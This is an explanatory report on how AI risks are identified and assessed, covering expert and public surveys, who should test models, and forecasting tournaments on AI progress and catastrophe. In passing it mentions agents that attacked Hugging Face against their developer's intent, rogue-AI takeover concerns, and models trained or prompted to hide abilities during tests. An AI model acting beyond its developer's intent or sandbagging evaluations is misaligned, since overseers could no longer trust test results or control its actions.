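On one question, every expert could choose their three greatest concerns from the whole list of risks. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked eighth on this question but 20th for severity. This may be because the severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, including damage to property, the environment and privacy, but not loneliness or mental health.

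Saeri and colleagues noticed this problem with another entry, the welfare of AI systems themselves. The scale had no column for harm to an AI, so they told the experts to adapt the human rights column. The experts found this so difficult that the researchers left the entry out of their charts and warned readers not to take its low ratings to mean that it is unimportant. They add that the scale probably undercounts harm to animals too.

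### Catastrophe and present harms

People who study AI risk have argued for years about whether to focus on possible catastrophes or on harms that are already happening, such as biased lending decisions. In July 2023, after two open letters called for the world to take the risk of extinction seriously, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and three researchers linked to Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, responded in the magazine *Noema*. They argued that a takeover by rogue AI was unlikely any time soon, that human attention is limited, and that making extinction a global priority would lead to heavy-handed regulation and obscure present harms.

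Blake Richards, one of the three, explained the point about attention with the example of a politician who hears a long list of AI risks. The politician will remember only a few, and extinction will certainly be among them, taking a place that could have gone to bias in mortgage decisions. Richards and the others objected to treating extinction like global warming, which every government spends money on, but they did not object to research on extinction.

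The usual reply is that worrying about one harm doesn't mean worrying less about another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, with 10,800 people in three survey experiments. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about its immediate effects or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which worried them more to begin with. This is evidence against the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts the public from immediate harms. But Richards was talking about politicians, who can take up only a limited number of issues, and an assessment with a six-week deadline has the same limit.

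The claim that rogue AI is a distant worry has held up less well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were a long way from taking over anything, but they did something their developer had not intended, and Anthropic raised its own risk rating partly because of incidents like it. In 2023 Richards compared the evidence about AI to climate science in the 1970s, before the data were clear, and expected to change priorities if the evidence became more like that of climate science around 2000. People who give priority to rogue AI should be able to say as clearly what would change their minds.

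Researchers who focus on catastrophe object that waiting for victims is a poor policy when the harm can't be undone. Their opponents reply that nobody can test the predictions. Richards imagines a palaeontologist who polls colleagues about a dinosaur's colour when there is almost no evidence. The poll would produce a percentage for each colour but add no knowledge. This criticism applies to parts of the Delphi study, whose experts disagreed most about risks without precedents, but much less to cybercrime, for which there are records.

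In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors describe AI safety as a community that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in decisions now. The community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and its members have spread into companies, universities and policy organisations. Ahmed and co-authors think outsiders can't evaluate the community's claims without understanding how it combines moral convictions with claims to knowledge.

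The community's shared origins make its agreement weaker evidence that its views are correct, but they give little reason to think those views are wrong. A threat model posted on a forum can still be correct, and researchers who study present harms also have their own conferences, funders and moral convictions.

Safety and ethics researchers seldom work together. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve large conferences on machine learning and language technology. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, and about 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two. If two communities of equal size mixed at random, only about half of their collaborations would stay within one community. Researchers can read each other's work without writing together, but those who do neither will draw up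 different lists of harms without noticing.

Harms that start small and accumulate are the most awkward cases for both sides. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that governments and companies treat people reasonably well partly because they need people's work and consent, and that this restraint could weaken as AI reduces that need. Nobody would report such a gradual change as an incident, and no test would catch it. The two sides agree more on remedies. In 2023 the Mila researchers suggested that both groups could back audits of AI systems, AI whose workings people can interpret, and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

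### What surveys of the public add

Surveys show that the public is more pessimistic about AI than the people who build it are, but the surveys are less useful to a team that wants to find harms missing from its own list.

The largest comparison is by the Pew Research Center, which in 2024 questioned more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 authors of AI papers. It found that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI's long-term impact to be positive. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked similar questions of 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public in 2025, and both groups were less hopeful than Pew's:

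| Answer | Practitioners | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on society is negative now | 46% | 83% |
| Its long-term impact will be negative | 51% | 77% |
| Its long-term impact will be positive | 33% | 10% |
| AI does no overall good in any of the areas listed | 21% | 56% |
| Companies may train on public data without explicit consent | 31% | 4% |

Loakman and Lin's sample is small and unusual. They recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a website where people swap surveys. Most respondents were European, and 30% of the public group worked in technology, though not in AI. Pew's figures are the better guide to the size of the gap, at least in the United States.

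Practitioners and the public ranked the areas of harm in much the same order, and both considered the reliability of information the worst affected. They differed mainly in how bad they thought things were. The exception is in the last row, where practitioners were almost eight times as likely as the public to accept training AI on people's work without asking. Practitioners' own work depends on that data, so a panel of them might well leave this harm off a list. It isn't a separate entry among the 24 risks either, although privacy and the devaluation of human creativity come close.

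Consulting more people doesn't always lengthen the list of harms to assess. Loakman and Lin asked practitioners and the public whether an AI system will ever need protections similar to human rights. On a scale from 1 to 5, practitioners averaged 2.29 and the public 1.75, so a public panel would probably have dropped AI welfare sooner than the experts did.

Respondents to a tick-box survey can choose only from the areas of harm the researchers thought of. To find a missing harm, someone has to ask open questions, read complaints, or spend time with the people affected.

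### The sheep farmers again

The best-known example of what such people can know is the case of the Cumbrian sheep farmers, described in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992) by Brian Wynne, the sociologist who interviewed them. In June 1986 the British government banned the sale and slaughter of sheep from the contaminated hills for three weeks. Scientists expected the level of radioactive caesium in the sheep to fall quickly because they were relying on studies of clay soils, which hold on to caesium. But the hill soils are acid and peaty, so the caesium stayed available to the plants and the sheep kept eating it. Some farms remained under restrictions until 2012.

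The farmers contributed knowledge of sheep and did not correct the chemistry. Officials advised them to hold their lambs back until the readings fell, but the farmers knew that the valleys didn't have enough grass and that overgrazing would damage the following seasons. The officials were assessing the safety of meat and did not include the ruin of hill farms among the harms they considered. Scientists also tested a mineral that absorbs caesium by spreading it on fenced plots and measuring the sheep inside. The farmers said that sheep used to open hills would lose condition behind fences, which would spoil the results. The scientists went ahead and later abandoned the experiment.

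Many farmers also suspected that some of the contamination was older than Chernobyl. They remembered the 1957 fire at the nearby Windscale nuclear site and the secrecy that followed. Officials at first denied that the contamination was older, but Wynne reports that scientists later traced about half of the caesium to earlier sources, including weapons tests and the fire.

The comparison with the farmers works well for people who use AI in a setting they know, such as nurses and teachers, because they understand the ward or the classroom and the developer understands the model. It works much less well for the public as a whole. The farmers had spent their lives on the same hills, but a new model may be a few months old and its replacement may behave differently. The farmers could also watch their own flocks, while chatbot users see only their own conversations and can't tell whether a bad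 answer is rare or common.

The comparison hardly works for catastrophes, because no group of people has lived with AI-designed weapons. The closest equivalents are specialists in related dangers, such as public health officials who have handled epidemics, and an assessment team can identify them in advance.

### What each group tends to overlook

Policy analysts and philosophers have gaps too. Analysts tend to think in the categories of existing law. SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition excludes harms spread thinly across many people, such as a chatbot making a million teenagers slightly lonelier. Philosophers are good at raising concerns that other people find strange, such as AI welfare, but less good at estimating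 how often something happens or identifying which step of a threat model is hard.

The easiest protection is for the team to publish a list of the harms it considered but did not assess, with a reason for each. For example, a company could write, "We did not test medical advice, because we had six weeks and no doctor." A customer who runs a clinic would then know to test the system's medical advice.

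In the table below, surveys support the rows on machine-learning academics and the public. The other rows are judgements based on each group's training and incentives, and many individuals won't fit them.

| Group | What it tends to overlook | Signs of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Harms that build up slowly outside the company, and harm from the race they are part of | Every harm listed is something a model can do in a test, and the rest are "addressed elsewhere" without an estimate |
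| Machine-learning academics | Arguments about future systems, and how criminals and ordinary users behave | They dismiss a risk because a current model failed at something, and cite nobody outside computer science |
| Safety researchers focused on catastrophe | Harms that hurt many people a little, and honest mistakes by AI systems | The list starts at mass death, and most of the citations lead back to a few organisations and forums |
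| Researchers focused on present harms | Harms that have no victims yet, and how fast models improve | All the evidence comes from past incidents, often with models no longer in use |
| Policy analysts | What a system can do when someone tries hard, and harms that no law names | The headings match those of a statute, and test scores appear without any account of how testers got them |
| Philosophers | How often things happen, and how real systems behave | The scenarios have ideal agents but no named models, dates or numbers |
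| Independent evaluators | Harms that are hard to turn into a test | The list matches the tests that the organisation already runs |
| The public | How common a harm is, and dangers that leave no trace in daily life | Vivid cases with no count, and concerns that follow the week's news |

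## Testing what a system can do

Once a team has chosen a harm and written a threat model, it has to test whether the system can carry out the steps. Developers have a stronger claim to this task than to any other part of the assessment.

Developers have the model before anyone else does. They can switch off its refusals, look at its internal workings, and ask the colleague who trained it why it keeps failing at something. Long tests need a lot of computing power, which developers already have. They can also start immediately, while an outside group first has to negotiate access. Victoria Westerhoff, who leads the Microsoft team that attacks the company's own AI systems, told a 2024 workshop that understanding a product well helps in understanding its potential harms, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

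Skill at elicitation is probably the hardest of these advantages to copy. A model's score depends on how testers word the task, which tools they supply and how often they let it try. Suppose a model breaks into a certain practice network on 10% of attempts. A tester who lets it try once will probably report that it can't do it. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

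$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

Criminals can try ten times, so the 65% is the more useful figure, unless somebody notices the early failures and locks them out.

### Should testing stay with the companies?

In May 2023, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, argued that governments lack the expertise to regulate AI and that nobody outside the industry knows enough to say where its limits should be (Hetzner, 2023, *Ex Google CEO wants A.I. regulation left up to Big Tech*). He wanted the leading companies to agree among themselves not to race to the bottom.

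The case for having developers assess risk is stronger when it comes to testing. Most of the people who are good at elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full abilities, work for companies that pay more than governments do. An official who misreads a test might approve a dangerous model or block a harmless one, and might never find out which mistake they had made.

The usual answer is that states regulate many industries whose work officials can't do themselves. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*, which replies to Schmidt directly, points out that the US government already licenses nuclear reactors, aircraft and the use of radio frequencies. Jang's *We can't regulate AI* cites Congress's 1887 requirement that railway fares be "reasonable and just", a rule that required no understanding of steam engines.

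Jang's advice to regulate the effects and uses of AI works for something like facial recognition in public squares, but not for a dangerous ability that nobody has used yet. Aircraft are a better comparison for testing than railways. Anyone can read a fare off a ticket, but a state that certifies aircraft has to employ people who can judge the engineering.

Governments can also employ AI testers if they pay for them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation received $10 million in 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that it is hard to recruit testers who could earn more in the private sector. The UK institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. According to Transformer's *Making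 CAISI the AI agency we need*, the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models list several weaknesses that the British testers found and none that the American testers found.

That comparison is a bit unfair to the Americans, because the companies chose what to list, and in June 2026 the Trump administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments. But Schmidt's claim that outsiders can't do this work looks much weaker than it did in 2023.

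Money doesn't guarantee a good public tester either. By November the US body had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center had no permanent leader.

The heads of the largest developers no longer make Schmidt's argument in public. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all want outsiders to test the most advanced models before release. A columnist in the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) suspects that the industry welcomes regulation only when it has designed the rules. Fortune (2026) describes Hassabis's proposal for a testing body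 that the leading developers would pay for, with independent technical experts on its board. The private sector would also supply most of the computers and technical staff, according to SiliconANGLE. Even so, the developers would no longer decide alone what to test.

### Who does the testing in other industries

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American. The regimes cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, the risks of financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. For each, the researchers asked who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

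Public bodies do more of the auditing when the possible harm to outsiders is large, the risk is uncertain, a company's claims are costly to check, and the information is sensitive. In aviation, they are heavily involved in developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. In nuclear cybersecurity, all parties help to develop the audit, officials and the plant's own staff collect the evidence, and only officials judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges the auditors. Private firms also do most of the auditing of company accounts.

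The number of products also matters. Officials cannot test every kind of radio device because there are too many, but they can more easily cover a few large firms. Only a few companies make the most advanced AI models, so in this respect AI is closer to nuclear power than to radio devices.

Stein and colleagues used rough measures, judging how rare a skill is by salaries (about $122,000 for a nuclear cybersecurity analyst) and public concern by the number of Google News results. They recorded who does the audits but not whether the audits work. The comparison would look the same if all nine industries had divided the work badly, so it shows what governments tend to do and is weaker evidence about what they should do.

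In several industries, including aviation and medicine, public bodies learned through continued access to information and then wrote more standardised guidelines. Over time, private auditors could take over some of the work. This bears directly on Schmidt's argument, because officials who wait until they understand a technology before they take part in testing it may never understand it.

For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that concern critical risks, involve sensitive information, and need more access to the model than customers have. Under public supervision, private auditors could run benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) and check a company's security and management. Direct testing would take hundreds of public employees in a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU, with up to a dozen for a single threat. If an employee costs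 $200,000 a year, the US center's $10 million would employ 50 people for a year, with nothing left for computers.

### The Oxford criteria

Stein and colleagues deal with whole regimes. A team that has to assign one test needs something finer, and the best attempt is a memo from Oxford, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* It describes four ways to develop a test:

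| Who develops the test | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute alone | Independent and secure, and can use classified information | Expensive, and does little to build up outside evaluators |
| A government institute with hired experts | Adds specialist knowledge, still has classified information, and is easier to supervise | Expensive, and takes coordination |
| Outside groups, with grants from governments or AI companies | Groups can repeat each other's work and try unusual methods | Less quality control and less public accountability |
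| The AI company | Highly expert and cheap | Conflict of interest, and less oversight |

The memo's abstract refers to nine criteria for choosing between these, but the text numbers only eight, four about the risk and four about the method. The first step is to rule out anyone who lacks the skill, money, security clearance or access to develop the test. The second is to ask which of the remaining candidates would be quickest, and whether they are independent enough given how serious the risk is. If a candidate's interests differ from the public's, it also matters whether, and how soon, a public body would notice that a test didn't work.

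Thurnherr and colleagues apply this to a test of whether a model helps a novice with dangerous biology by explaining information that is already public. They don't discuss tests of long software tasks, which matter because a model that can do such tasks unaided might also speed up AI research. The table applies their eight criteria to both tests. The biology answers largely follow their example, and the software answers are this report's judgement.

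| Criterion | Does the model help a novice with dangerous biology? | Can the model finish long software tasks unaided? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Biologists who know where novices go wrong, and few have experience of such tests | Experienced software engineers |
| Secret information | Probably none | None |
| Urgency | High if harm could come soon and no good test exists | High, since models improve quickly |
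| Incentive to prevent the harm | Weaker for a company, because most victims would be outsiders | Mixed, because the company also sells coding ability |
| Access to the model | Little, unless the company will let anyone download the model | Early and repeated, because testers adjust the tools to each model |
| Cost | Fairly low, according to the memo | High, with long runs and engineers to do the same tasks for comparison |
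| Skill with the method | Running experiments on people | Keeping a model working for hours |
| Ease of checking | Another group has to repeat the study | Easy for a success, since the program either works or doesn't |

### Two tests, two testers

Many organisations could develop the biology test, including universities, biosecurity groups and government institutes, and a developer would have to hire biologists to do it. Since the harm could be enormous and others can do the work, the developer's advantages matter little here. Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that governments should fund several outside groups and perhaps also require companies to develop tests that others can check.

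The usual method is an uplift study, which measures how much a model improves people's performance. One group of novices might attempt a harmless laboratory task with the model's help while another attempts it without. Running one takes the skills of a social scientist or a medical researcher more than those of a programmer. Suppose 3 of 20 people succeed without the model and 6 of 20 succeed with it. The success rate has doubled, but with such small groups the model's true effect could plausibly be anywhere from lowering the rate by 10 percentage points to raising it by 40. Reliably detecting a 15-point difference would take about 120 people in each group, so the memo may be too optimistic about the cost.

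A small change in what is being tested can change who should do the testing. Developing a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons may require classified information and deep access to the model. Thurnherr and colleagues assign this test to government institutes, working in-house.

The developer is best placed to test a model on software tasks because it has the engineers, the computers and months of practice with it. A specialist evaluator such as METR could also run these tests, but only with early access. The developer still has a conflict of interest, since a high score helps to sell the model but may commit the company to expensive precautions when it appears in a risk report.

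Developers can acceptably test their own models because others can check the results, though only successes are easy to check. If a model finishes a task, anyone can run the program and confirm that it works. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have stopped too soon. A sensible arrangement is therefore for the developer to run the test, and for an outside evaluator to keep some tasks of its own secret and retry the tasks the model failed.

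The invented company's hacking test falls between these cases. Thurnherr and colleagues would give outside groups grants to test for cyber misuse where the testing needs only the access that ordinary users have. But the company switched off the model's refusals for its test, and an outsider can't do that without the company's help.

The memo doesn't say how much weight each criterion should get and isn't meant as a detailed algorithm, so two careful people could sort the same test differently. Urgency is the criterion most open to abuse. Thurnherr and colleagues advise that when harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, the quickest actor should develop one. Developers set their own release dates, so a company that leaves six weeks for testing makes itself the only candidate to develop the test.

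Neither example covers AI's wider effects, such as those on teenagers or labour markets. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) finds that outsiders such as governments and civic groups are often best placed to assess these effects, although the companies that run AI products may hold the data on how people use them.

### Designing a test and running it

A group can write a test without being able to run it. In a 2025 exercise by government AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running any of the models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to distinguish control over a test's design from control over the computers, money and model access needed to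 run it.

Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. No group that controlled only the design achieved more than partial independence. This follows partly from their definition, which counts evaluators as fully independent only if they can keep going without a provider's approval. The distinction is still useful, because the experts on Hassabis's proposed board might choose every question and yet have to stop if the companies withdrew their computers.

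### How to recognise a weak test

Poor elicitation is the most common flaw to look for, and it usually shows in what a report leaves out. A score is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed. Some testers also count refusals as failures, which confuses what a model can do with what it will do. Readers can check for poor elicitation by comparing the risk report with the launch announcement. If the company gave the model tools and many attempts to get an impressive coding score, but one attempt and no tools when it tested for hacking, the hacking score is probably too low. A company could also cheat, since people can train or prompt a model to hide an ability during a test, as Thurnherr and colleagues note.

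Tests done without a domain specialist often measure the wrong step. The invented company nearly tested whether its model could write a program that locks files, which criminals can already buy. A model may answer every exam question on virology and be no help to someone whose cell cultures keep dying. Warning signs in a report are acknowledgments of unnamed "experts" with no mention of their fields, or no explanation of why the tested step is the hard one.

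The right specialists for a test may come from outside science. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* says that tests of whether AI tools are accessible should involve disabled people and take place partly in homes and workplaces. It also warns that outside evaluators often share a social circle and a view of AI risk with developers' staff, so hiring them doesn't necessarily bring in new knowledge.

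The last weakness arises when a developer designs the test it will be judged by. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, complained at the 2024 workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Even an honest developer may choose tasks its model handles safely, set the pass mark after seeing the results, or replace a test when a new model does alarmingly well on it. Sometimes there is a good reason to replace a test, for example because it has become too easy for current models, and then the report should explain the reason and include the score on the old test.

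Chowdhury and colleagues want evaluators to record the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence they need before testing begins, and to justify any later changes. Developers could do this too. Their most revealing entry would be the result that would stop the release, because if nobody at the company can name one, the test has no bearing on the decision.

The paper also suggests that evaluators take proficiency tests to prove their skill, as forensic laboratories do. Someone commissioning an assessment could run a simple version by giving the testers an older model whose abilities are well known, without telling them what those abilities are, and counting how many they find.

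## Turning evidence into a probability

The invented company's estimate of three more hospitals a year depends on a judgement that the model would raise amateurs' success rate to 1 in 200, and no test could replace that judgement.

The engineers who built the model or specialists such as the hospital technician could make the judgement. The company could also hire superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on many subjects. Most of them earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, which asked mainly about world politics. They usually have no special knowledge of hospitals or AI.

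### Scoring a forecast

One forecast of 20% can't be right or wrong, but a few dozen forecasts can show how good a forecaster is. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster says 20% about fifty events, about ten of them will happen.

The Brier score measures accuracy more generally. Write $p$ for the forecast probability, and $o$ for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average squared difference over all $N$ forecasts:

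$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose Ann and Ben each forecast which of ten hospitals criminals will successfully attack this year, and the criminals succeed at two. Ann gave every hospital a 20% chance. She is off by 0.8 twice and by 0.2 eight times, so her average squared error is (2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04) / 10 = 0.16. Ben gave 90% to the two hospitals that were successfully attacked and 10% to the others. He is off by 0.1 every time, so his average squared error is 0.01. Ann's calibration is perfect and Ben's is slightly off, but only Ben's forecasts identified which hospitals to protect.

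The Brier score is much less useful for rare events. If an event has a 1 in 100 chance of happening, a forecaster who correctly says 1% scores 0.0099 on average, and one who says it's impossible scores 0.0100. The logarithmic score, a common alternative, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about an event that then happens.

### Forecasters against specialists

Superforecasters are famous mainly because of reports that they beat experts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) distinguishes that claim from the claims that they beat the public and that they beat simple statistical models. Older research doesn't settle whether superforecasters beat experts. The political experts in Philip Tetlock's study did better than chance, although they struggled to beat people from other fields and a forecast that repeated past rates. *Long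 range subjective probability* uses these results to correct the common reading of the study as proof that experts know nothing.

The best direct test that includes AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, recruited 169 people for it between June and October 2022. The tournament's report lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a summary on a web forum, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, explained their reasons and tried to persuade each other.

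By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

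On AI, both groups expected too little. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

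If these were four yes-or-no questions, the experts' Brier score would be 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82, where lower is better. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% each time would have scored 0.25. The comparison is harsh because AI did surprisingly well on all four, but a company whose risk estimate assumes slow progress should take note of it.

The experts may have done better than the superforecasters on AI because specialists tend to expect a lot from the technology they study, and in AI that happened to be right. They were also more optimistic about climate technology, where optimism made their forecasts less accurate. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. Thirty-eight questions are too few to show whether the experts' lead on AI came from optimism or from knowing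 more.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median beat the first rule, though only weakly, and did not beat the second.

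The hospital company would gain more from asking ten people separately and taking the median than from finding the ideal person to ask. It should also make a forecast from the current trend in hospital attacks, and ask anyone whose estimate differs from it to explain why. The forecast can't replace the ten people's judgement, because the trend comes from years before the model existed.

### Disagreement about the long run

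The tournament also asked about catastrophes by 2100, and the two groups' forecasts differed widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports median expert forecasts of a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction, from all causes. The superforecasters' medians were 9% and 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI. The AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

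In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of argument, with bonuses for persuading others, changed few participants' minds. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

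Some participants blame the format. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time the details had faded from memory. Another wanted to talk to opponents directly instead of leaving them comments.

The two groups also joined for different reasons. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Those who stayed probably cared more about extinction than their colleagues did.

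The most accurate short-term forecasters disagree about the risks by 2100. The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-run risks, so nobody's forecasting record can yet settle that disagreement.

### The standing panel

In June 2025 the institute started a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds. The 339 experts consist of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

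The panel's forecasts don't support the common assumption that economists are sceptical about AI and industry staff are enthusiastic. The researchers compared each pair of professions on each suitable question, and 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20.

Individual experts disagreed widely. They were asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems (seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040. A quarter put the probability above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. If AI does so, the optimistic quarter would get Brier scores below 0.04 and the pessimistic quarter would get scores above 0.49. Choosing a panel by profession would not separate the two groups.

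This seems to conflict with Field's survey, in which safety researchers and academics gave very different answers. But Field asked whether people agreed with broad statements about danger, while the panel mostly asked for numbers that can be checked later. The panel also doesn't treat safety researchers as a separate group, so it may hide a difference between them and everyone else.

The panel's forecasts differ most from those of the heads of AI companies. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, and a few months later he warned of 10% to 20% unemployment within five years. The median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by 2030. Company heads know about unreleased models, but their forecasts also help them raise money.

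The panel has since shifted towards expecting faster progress. In a round from April to May 2026, it again answered a question from summer 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale for ranking technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose by 0.20 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39, while the public's barely changed.

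That round also asked about the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Superforecasters expected AI to reach eight hours in 2028, while experts expected 2030. In 2022 superforecasters had predicted slower AI progress than experts did, so they seem to have learned from that.

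This survey defined AGI roughly as affordable AI that outperforms the best tenth of professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree it exists before 2100. The panel's median date of 2050 is conditional on this happening, so it is easy to misquote. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% chance implied by the median date gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, although combining medians this way is rough.

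### The panel on major harm

In the next round, in May and June 2026, participants estimated the risk of harm directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median probabilities of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Forecasters mostly expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure.

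For worse outcomes, the panel gave separate forecasts for different speeds of AI progress. This table gives the median expert's chance that, within some five-year period, AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive:

| By | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Conditional forecasts like these are more useful to a government than one overall number because they show how much of the danger the forecasters connect with the speed of AI progress. They don't prove that slowing AI down would remove that danger, because a world with slow progress might be safer for other reasons too.

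The forecast closest to the hospital example is of losses to cybercrime. Victims reported almost $21 billion of losses to the FBI for 2025. For 2031, the median expert expects $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The FBI publishes this figure every year, so anyone will be able to check the forecasts, and a company could compare its own threat model with them now.

Rules for settling forecasts can produce odd results. The panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order didn't count because the models were already on sale.

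### When the wording changes the answer

The panel's best-known early result came from a misreported question. The first version of the white paper stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of what had happened.

Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress is 20% likely and is asked what share of the panel will predict it. She expects 90% to predict it if it is going to happen and 10% if it isn't, so the average share she expects is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. If she gives the most likely share instead, she answers 10%. If she misreads the question as being about her own belief, she answers 20%. Unless we know which of these she did, we can't work out what she thinks from her answer.

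Readers of a web forum noticed the mistake, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question. The institute corrected its text in November 2025, though copies with the old wording are still online. It had a decent reason to ask panellists to predict a vote, because people in 2030 will argue about whether progress was rapid, whereas votes can be counted. But it could have asked for their own probabilities as well.

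In a separate survey for the tournament, members of the public put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages. Another group saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Its median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. One of the institute's staff wrote that the size of the effect surprised the team, and guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible. They may well be, but even a much smaller effect would be bigger than the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates.

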